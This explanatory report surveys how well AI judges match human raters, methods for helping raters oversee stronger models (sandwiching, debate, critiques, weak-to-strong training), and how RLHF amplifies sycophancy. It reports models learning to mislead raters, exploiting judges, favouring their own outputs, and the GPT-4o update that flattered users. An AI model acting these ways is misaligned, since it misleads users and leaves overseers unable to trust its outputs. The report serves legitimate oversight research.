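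Labelling was the easiest job to hand over to AI. The later experiments also gave AI much of the checking, so their results depend more on AI judges being right. People set the standard in all five experiments. None tested people's remaining job, reacting as users, over time. Crowdworkers talked to the 2022 assistants, but they were paid testers who judged each reply immediately, and nobody asked later whether the advice had helped.

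## Tests of AI judges against human judgement

When a model takes over labelling or checking, the results are only as good as its judgements. To validate an AI judge, researchers measure how often its choices match the labels people have already given to a set of comparisons. They also need to know how often two people agree on those comparisons. A judge that matches human labels 66% of the time is poor if people agree with one another 90% of the time, but about as good as a person if they agree 65% of the time.

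In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured how often GPT-4 agreed with people and how often people agreed with one another. On answers to general questions, the rates were 85% and 81%. These figures leave out ties, which include pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%.

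An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another because people make random mistakes. If every comparison has a right answer and mistakes are independent, 81% agreement between people implies that each person is right about 89% of the time, and 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people implies that GPT-4 is right about 94% of the time.

### Equal agreement with unequal errors

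An AI judge's mistakes may not be independent. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers from two equally good models, X and Y. Each person picks the better answer in 85 pairs, and their mistakes favour X as often as Y. Two people will agree on about 75 pairs. An AI judge that gets 85 pairs right will also agree with each person on about 75. But X writes longer answers, and all 15 of the judge's mistakes favour X. The judge therefore gives X 65 wins, while people give it about 50.

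The agreement rate makes this judge look like one more person, yet it finds a clear winner between two equal models.

Researchers can detect the problem by counting how many disagreements go in each direction. In this example, the judge and one person disagree on about 25 pairs, and the judge favours X in 20 of them. Disagreements between two people would split evenly. With 400 pairs labelled by both the judge and a person, researchers could measure the judge's 15-point lean towards X to within about five points.

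Matching the rate at which humans agree with each other is also weak evidence that an AI judge is reliable when that rate is low. On some qualities, the three psychiatrists agreed so little that a judge scoring replies almost at random would come close to their level of agreement.

### Answer order

Researchers isolate the effect of order by showing the judge the same two answers twice, with their positions swapped the second time. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, while an early version of Claude did so for only 24%. Most of the changed verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

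Position bias persists in recent models. Baig, Joren and Benton tested in *TASTE* (August 2026) whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the probability a model gave its choice by up to 25 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues used easier material and counted changed verdicts, not changes in probability, so the two results do not show whether the bias has shrunk since 2023.

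The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, as Lee and colleagues did, which doubles the number of judgements. Averaging removes the advantage of coming first, but Baig and colleagues found that the models whose results changed most with the order still tended to do worse after averaging. A large change may mean that a model has little basis for preferring either proposal.

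### Length and style

A preference for long answers is harder to isolate, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude each rated the padded version higher in 21 cases, but GPT-4 did so in only two.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, instead told a version of GPT-4 to be either concise or detailed. An AI judge gave it a win rate against a fixed set of answers of 23% when concise and 64% when detailed. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the verdicts to estimate the win rates if the competing answers had been equally long, and got 42% and 52%. The remaining gap could be bias, or the detailed answers could have been better. Adjusting for length can also make a judge worse, as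 with the machine-written summaries whose quality rose with their length.

Even a small effect of style on AI judges' scores can matter, because many studies use these judges to measure small improvements. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, gave more weight in training to comparisons between answers that they estimated to be reliable. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers out of 100 for accuracy, relevance, completeness and expression. The method beat ordinary training in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and training algorithm, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be random noise, but it could arise if GPT-4o gave slightly higher scores to some habit of style that the new method encouraged.

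### A judge's own answers

Xia and colleagues list a preference for similar models among the known biases of AI judges. A strong model may deserve the high marks it gives its own answers, so Zheng and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher. The researchers considered their data insufficient to establish a bias.

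In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. They trained models to distinguish their own summaries from those written by people and other models. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. This suggests that the preference depends partly on recognition and not only on quality.

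A judge from another company, or a panel of judges, helps only if the judges have different preferences. Removing a model's name from an answer does little, because the judge can still recognise the writing.

### Instructions and examples

An AI judge's agreement with humans can change with its instructions. In TASTE, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched researchers' preferences 46% of the time with no rubric and 60% of the time with the rubric the researchers had used. Adding examples of researchers' preferences to the rubric raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 48% to 54% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The highest score in this experiment was 66%, by Kimi K3 with both the rubric and examples.

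Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that the examples often led the models to use crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked, so they left the examples out of the main test. A developer who tries many prompts on the same labelled pairs and keeps the best one will overestimate the judge, unless they confirm the result on a separate set of pairs.

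Showing the judge the correct answer helps when one is known. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 with its ordinary prompt misjudged 14 of 20 cases involving mathematics. It misjudged six when told to work through the problem first, and three when it also had a reference solution. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly has experts write guidance that a model uses to grade long scientific answers. With such guidance, the judge needs to know less about the subject, but it still has to recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording.

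### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests AI on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and produced a finished piece for each one, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared that piece with an AI model's version, without knowing which was which.

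The team also trained an AI grader to predict the experts' verdicts. On 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If every comparison had a winner and mistakes were independent, the experts would be right about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%. These estimates are rough because experts could also declare a tie. OpenAI offered the grader as an experimental service but said it was not reliable enough to replace experts.

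The overall agreement rate also does not show whether the grader favours some models over others. The experts found Claude Opus 4.1 especially good at presentation, such as formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 at accuracy. A grader that gave slightly too much weight to presentation could reverse the two models' ranking while its agreement with experts barely changed.

### Medical criteria

The HealthBench grader has a narrower task. It checks whether an answer meets one criterion at a time, such as telling a user with signs of a stroke to seek emergency care. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test in *HealthBench*, compared GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians' decisions on 34 criteria that physicians had agreed were important.

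The researchers used the macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to how well a grader spots met and unmet criteria, so a grader cannot do well by always answering yes. A perfect grader would score 1, and one that guessed would score about 0.5 at most. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. The researchers scored each physician against the others in the same way and compared the results across seven themes, including emergencies and questions with too little context. GPT-4.1 beat the average physician in five themes and ranked in the top half in six. In the remaining theme, it did better than a third of the physicians.

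By this measure, GPT-4.1 was about as consistent with physicians as they were with one another. But the comparison covered only the benchmark's 34 general criteria, out of more than 48,000 in total, most of them written for a single conversation. The result also doesn't apply to GPT-4o-mini, the smaller model that Gunjal and colleagues used as a grader in rubric training.

Splitting a judgement into criteria makes the grader's task easier, but if the physicians left a dangerous drug interaction out of the criteria, a grader that applied them perfectly would still miss it.

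### Research proposals

No comparable checklist exists for the proposals in TASTE, because researchers have to estimate whether a project will work and whether its results would matter. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when defences against attacks on a model do well in tests but fail in real use.

Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. Four of them judged the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

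Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues from the other pair only 53% of the time, little better than guessing. Agreement afterwards was 49%, so discussion did not help overall. But among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%.

The team therefore built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about. That researcher's preference became the gold label. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate human accuracy, the team compared the gold labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller. The scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time.

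Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models in the main test, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. More reasoning also helped it by a similar amount when it scored one proposal at a time, and no other model improved with more reasoning in both formats.

Some of the models' mistakes seem to have come from not following the rubric, which told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that they had chosen on this basis 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised accuracy on such pairs by 17 percentage points, which is about three more correct choices, since there were only 18 pairs.

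#### What 92 pairs can show

A judge that guesses on 92 pairs will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and Fable 5's score was only just above that range. It was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one did as well. The improvement with more reasoning is some evidence that Fable 5's score was not luck. But some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so misjudging one proposal can lower a model's score by several points.

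The human estimate is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about nine points, but the 17-point gap between the researchers and Fable 5 is larger than chance would normally produce. So the test is better at showing that models fall short of people than at ranking the models.

The other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing. Many of them are strong at mathematics and programming, so those skills apparently do not carry over to predicting researchers' preferences. Guessing can produce even the lowest score, about 41%, so that score does not show that a model consistently prefers the proposals that researchers reject.

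#### Expert preferences as the right answer

Each gold label is one researcher's opinion. If the researchers' mistakes were independent and equally common, their 77% agreement with each other would mean that each was right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score only about 87% against these labels.

The researchers also had only ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and then an hour to discuss them. A reader commenting on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The same reader noted that Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. The researchers and Fable 5 might both have done better with more time and better tools.

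Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time could correct many of these errors. In another 23%, they disagreed about factual questions that an experiment might settle, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, so there may have been no right answer for a judge to find.

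SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can spot flawed methods in 1,099 real research proposals. Its labels are based on a different source, peer reviews, which can be wrong but were not collected for the test. Experts also judged 327 of the proposals from the text alone.

Actual results are a stronger standard. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The study measured how much computing the experiments needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best attempts by 24 human experts, although the margin of error ranges from a slight advantage to a fourfold one.

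This does not contradict TASTE, because choosing the next experiment after seeing results is a different skill from judging a plan in advance. Baig and colleagues also did not test Opus 5.5. But the result means that a model which cannot predict researchers' preferences may still make good research decisions. If a model disagreed with researchers because it had better judgement, the disagreement would lower its TASTE score.

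### Where AI judges match people

The table shows the three tests that measured agreement on comparisons.

| What the judge compared | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to general questions, without ties (GPT-4) | 85% | 81% |
| Professional work (GDPval grader) | 66% | 71% |
| Safety research proposals (Fable 5) | 60% | 77% |

The judge in the last row is by far the newest, so its low score reflects the difficulty of the task, not the judge's age. Scores also depend on which pairs are selected. Before the researchers filtered their judgements, they agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, and a judge that guessed would have agreed with them almost as often.

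AI judges do about as well as people when the text contains what they need to decide, such as when one answer is clearly better or a physician has already specified what to look for. On questions with checkable answers, the best current models may well be more accurate than most raters, in which case agreement with those raters would understate the models' ability. There is weaker evidence that AI judges match people on finished professional work, where a judge has to weigh accuracy against presentation. Models do not yet reliably predict which plans experts prefer when the plans' value depends on future results, and only those results can show whether the experts were right.

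## Experiments on helping raters judge work beyond their expertise

A rater who can't follow a proof can still see that it is neatly laid out and ends with the expected result. If a wrong proof has the same features, the rater may prefer it, and training then rewards those features instead of correctness. The same can happen with a program that fails only on rare inputs, or a diagnosis that ignores one symptom. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training models on feedback from hurried raters can raise the raters' approval without making answers more correct. Developers can hire experts, but experts are scarce and disagree with one another, and models may overtake them too on some tasks. Researchers have therefore tested whether AI can help people judge work they could not judge alone.

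### Checking non-experts against experts

Experimenters can test such help only if they know the right answers and the raters do not. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called sandwiching, taken from an earlier proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It uses a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts work with the model, without expert help, until they trust the results. The experts then check those results. A method that passes this test repeatedly might also work on tasks that no expert can check.

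Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, using the known answers to multiple-choice questions in place of the experts. Participants could chat freely with an AI assistant. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, which was too little time to read it.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
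| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The results come from only four people per task. The team excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well unaided to count as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. People overseeing a model on questions that nobody can answer would not have this feedback.

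Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Harder questions may have led to longer chats, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and copying the model on the rest. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 55% alone. If the model is right 60% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, the same person can score 76% by copying it whenever they are unsure. That is 16 points better than the model, even though the person has detected none of its errors on the questions they could not answer themselves. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

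### Aided raters in recent experiments

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that participants knew little about. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw an AI's answer, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

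The AI was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. At 20 minutes a question, they would have spent about 1,700 hours on research and done no better than by copying the AI's answers. The research also made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

A larger experiment shows what can produce such a flat result. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short explanation. The table gives the results per 1,000 questions, with each answer decided by a vote among three raters.

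| | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters right | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Aided raters right | 546 | 71 | 617 |

The total hardly changed, but the raters corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors, and those corrections are the main reason for having people check a model. A second kind of help, in which Gemini split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers, produced a similar pattern. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of the help. For some questions, the assistant worked without the web search that the benchmarked model had used, so part of the loss may come from poorer advice.

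The raters did not know which of the three answers the assistant ranked first, and the answers appeared in random order. Yet when the top-ranked answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying models and 16% on questions about emotional intelligence. The top-ranked answer was probably also the most convincing to read, so raters faced the original problem again.

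Unaided raters were sometimes right when Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78%, against 65% for Sonnet alone. On questions held back for testing, the best possible score from choosing between two sources was higher for a person and a model than for Sonnet and Gemini, because the two models made more of the same mistakes. But Shi and colleagues found no dependable way to tell when the person was right. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and raters, and even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone.

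#### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind had more success by giving raters less information. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the raters judged 71.3% correctly and the fact-checker 60.5%.

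The team then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for these doubtful sentences. Where the fact-checker's verdict was right, search results and selected quotations raised the accuracy of individual raters from 71% to 79%, and where it was wrong, they did not measurably lower accuracy. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right, but where it was wrong, these raters did significantly worse than unaided ones. When the team used the fact-checker's confident verdicts and left the doubtful sentences to raters who saw the search results and quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

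By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75% to 83%. Seeing the evidence no longer improved their judgements, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence made their judgements worse. A developer who relies on an aid would have to keep testing it as the raters and the models change.

Splitting up a task can also keep raters from seeing the model's overall verdict. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini break hard questions into smaller ones and pass the low-confidence ones to a person. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, fell by 42 on the GPQA-Diamond science test and did not change on tests of deception. Each figure is based on about 30 questions or fewer. In the deception tests, the smaller questions covered the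 topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI giving the advice was behaving suspiciously.

### Labels that are human only in name

A rater who copies the AI adds a label to the dataset but no information. This over-reliance is hard to detect from agreement rates or overall accuracy. Careful raters will also agree often with an AI that is usually right, and copying can raise accuracy. If a rater who is right 75% of the time starts copying an AI that is right 90% of the time, label accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, but the rater catches none of the AI's errors.

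An experiment can detect copying by comparing aided and unaided raters on the items that the AI gets wrong. In Shi and colleagues' data, accuracy on those items fell from 37% without aid to 21% with it. An experiment can also record each person's judgement before and after the advice. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues did this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for an answer that was right only about half the time. When the adviser was right and the person had been wrong, the person switched in 75% of sessions. When the adviser was wrong and the person had been right, they switched in 51%. Pure copying would make both figures 100%, and perfect judgement would make the second one zero, so these people could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not reliably.

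Experimenters can also plant errors in the advice. *EduPanel* (2026) describes such a test with an AI judge of teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the judge's correct outputs. They mostly kept their own ratings, revising 21% after a planted error and 17% after a correct output. An expert can therefore miss an error without letting it affect the label, so a test of over-reliance should check the final rating as well as whether the expert objected. Developers could run the same check during ordinary labelling by including a few items with known answers and deliberately wrong advice.

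Copying an AI judge's verdicts does particular damage when developers use human labels to measure that judge's bias. Suppose a judge favours model A by 5 percentage points, and raters who see its verdicts adopt them in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The measured bias drops to about 2.5 points, so subtracting it removes only half the error. If the raters always copy, the judge appears to have no bias. Raters whose labels are used to measure bias should therefore judge before they see any AI verdict. The same worry applies to Skywork's project, where raters with search and AI tools produced more useful labels. Skywork evaluated the reward models trained on those labels but did not measure how often the raters simply accepted a tool's answer.

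### Critiques and invented faults

A critique points a rater to a specific fault, which may be easier to check than the whole answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train models to point out problems in code. On code with naturally occurring model errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. In ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, the critics found hundreds of errors, even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

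But the critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The contractors apparently helped more by rejecting bad criticisms than by finding extra bugs.

Whether critiques help can depend on the rater's ability to check them. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are faulty, and a critic finds 8 of them but also reports faults in 20 of the 90 sound programs. A rater who believes every critique will misjudge 22 programs, while one who ignores the critic and passes everything will misjudge 10. A critic that catches 80% of faults can therefore make the labels less accurate if the rater can't check its reports.

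The latest test of AI reviewers, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), used 10 psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Combining reviewers finds more errors, but it also adds up their false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

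### Debate between models

In a debate, a second model can challenge a made-up flaw or a misleading argument before the judge decides, but it is unclear whether the judge can tell which model has the stronger case.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong statement half the time, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

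The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may come from people who dropped a false belief and became unsure. With roughly 100 people per condition, the final nine-point gap between debate and the single adviser could also be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims gives stronger evidence for debate. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% over 448 debates and fell from 61% to 60% over 448 sessions with a single adviser. Half of the participants were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, and debate improved their accuracy about as much as it improved the others'.

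Both comparisons favor debate, because a single adviser who is wrong half the time is a poor source. Real assistants are right much more often on most questions, and a person who defers to one will do well. Recchia and colleagues tested this more realistic case with 192 people, who chatted with a model that answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group scored 73% and the other group 69%, so both did worse than the model alone. Reading both sides helped on the questions that the model got wrong, though the team had not planned that analysis.

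#### Missing information and missing skill

Studies from 2024 suggest that debate works best when the judge lacks information. In one common set-up, used in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters can read a story that the judge cannot see. Carro and colleagues summarise that paper as finding that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. By contrast, when judges had a single adviser, Recchia and colleagues report that they agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in an earlier experiment with people arose because the single adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can point that evidence out to the judge.

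A judge may have all the relevant information but lack the skill to evaluate it. Two debaters can direct the judge to the step in a proof they disagree about, but a judge who doesn't know the mathematics still can't tell who is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested judges who lacked information and judges who lacked only skill, using weaker models as stand-ins for humans. On every task, including mathematics and programming, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser randomly assigned an answer to defend. But Carro and colleagues note that when the judge had all the information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

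*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped on code and logic tasks when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. For very weak judges, a cooperative format may be easier to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest model judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but slightly lowered that of stronger judges.

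Most of these experiments used debate only to reach a verdict, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used it to train a model. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, the first replied, and an AI judge decided. Carro and colleagues call the result the first evidence that such training makes a model exploit flaws in its reward less than ordinary RLAIF does. They also cite a study in which debaters trained on mathematics learned to exploit the judge. The judge in both studies was a model. In Carro and colleagues' results, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 85% to 90%, but that of Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to fall from 85% to 79%. If people also respond differently to the same debates, tests with model judges are a weak guide to how human raters would do.

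### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The aids so far try to improve the labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked in 2023 whether a capable model could learn the right lesson from labels that stay poor. They let a small model play the part of the human rater and used its labels to train a larger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the aim as surpassing the weak supervisor and approaching what the strong model would achieve with correct labels. Researchers can express the result as

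share of the gap closed = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels and 90% after training on correct ones, the strong model has closed half the gap between 60% and 90%. It gets only 25% of the questions wrong, even though 40% of the labels it was trained on were wrong.

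The usual explanation is that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) states the assumption that weak labels only have to elicit this knowledge. The supervisor's mistakes must also be hard to imitate. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), which surveys the theory, cites a proof that strong models surpass their supervisors when they cannot fit the supervisors' errors. Other work it cites finds that the gain rises with disagreement between the two models.

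Later methods aim to use the weak labels better. Some combine several weak supervisors and learn how much weight to give each, while *DC-W2S* (2026) picks out the most useful parts of a noisy dataset on biological reasoning. Bias is harder to deal with. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses three strategies mathematically and shows that none of them reliably recovers the correct answers from biased weak labels. It proposes a fourth that does better in theory but is impractical to implement.

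Human raters may be worse teachers than small models in this respect. A small model's mistakes can be erratic, which leaves a stronger model with no simple rule to copy. Many human mistakes follow simple rules, such as preferring a fluent explanation or an answer with links, and a model trained on human writing is well equipped to learn those rules. It could then score higher on raters' labels by predicting what they will approve of instead of what is correct.

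Results may also depend on where the strong model's knowledge comes from. People have often written about the tasks used in today's experiments, so the model has seen much of what it needs in its training text. A model that discovers something new in biology or mathematics may not have learned a human concept that the labels could draw out. Researchers in these experiments also have the correct answers, so they can calculate how much of the gap the strong model has closed. When raters are the weak supervisors and nobody knows the answers, they may give the same ratings to a model that has become more accurate than they are and to one that has learned to produce answers they like.

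## Evidence from assistants in use and from the labelling trade

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much too agreeable. When a user jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". It also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. They show how users' approval had shaped both the training and the decision to release the update.

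### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

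ChatGPT's feedback buttons offer far more data than any group of hired raters could. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a thousand clicked a button once a week, OpenAI would collect 500,000 ratings a week. But a click records only someone's immediate reaction to an answer. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

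*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail. OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update, picked a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave different ones to small groups of users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said that it felt off, because it flattered users and did too much to prolong the conversation.

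| Check before release | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | High scores | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A/B test | Users liked the update | It measured approval, which flattery can raise |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response |

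A larger A/B test would not have helped, since it would only have measured the same preference more precisely. Both the training signal and the final test were also biased towards what users liked in the short term.

The release finished on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' complaints had exposed a problem that users' clicks probably helped to cause. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who may differ from those in the A/B test, and who were reacting to a pattern across many conversations instead of choosing between single answers.

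The case is weaker evidence about the exact cause. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the restored version was itself sycophantic. That version dates from late March, so the signal added in April cannot explain its sycophancy.

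After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. These changes shift some influence from the many users who give feedback by clicking to a few people who know what behaviour the company wants.

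### From a mild preference to a flattering model

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that raters tended to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs. They had GPT-4 label the answers in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, including this one, truthfulness and empathy, then used the features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

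To test what happens when flattery and truth conflict, the team next collected 266 misconceptions and prepared two answers to each, one that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. The reward model behind Claude 2 usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

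The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because Sharma and colleagues had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The experiment suggests what raters could accept from a model that is good at flattery, but it doesn't measure how often raters see such answers in ordinary work.

A preference of a few percentage points can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose that 55% of the time, raters prefer an answer that endorses a user's false belief to one that corrects it. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the endorsing answer a score about 0.20 higher. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that endorsed the false belief 20% of the time before training would do so 65% of the time afterwards. If raters instead preferred the correction 55% of the time, the rate would fall to about 3%.

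*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for answers that endorse a false belief than for answers that correct it, where r is an answer's score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The exponential gives great weight to very high scores, so a few flattering answers with such scores can raise sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. If a model never endorses the false belief before training, its sycophancy won't rise, because there are no endorsing answers to amplify.

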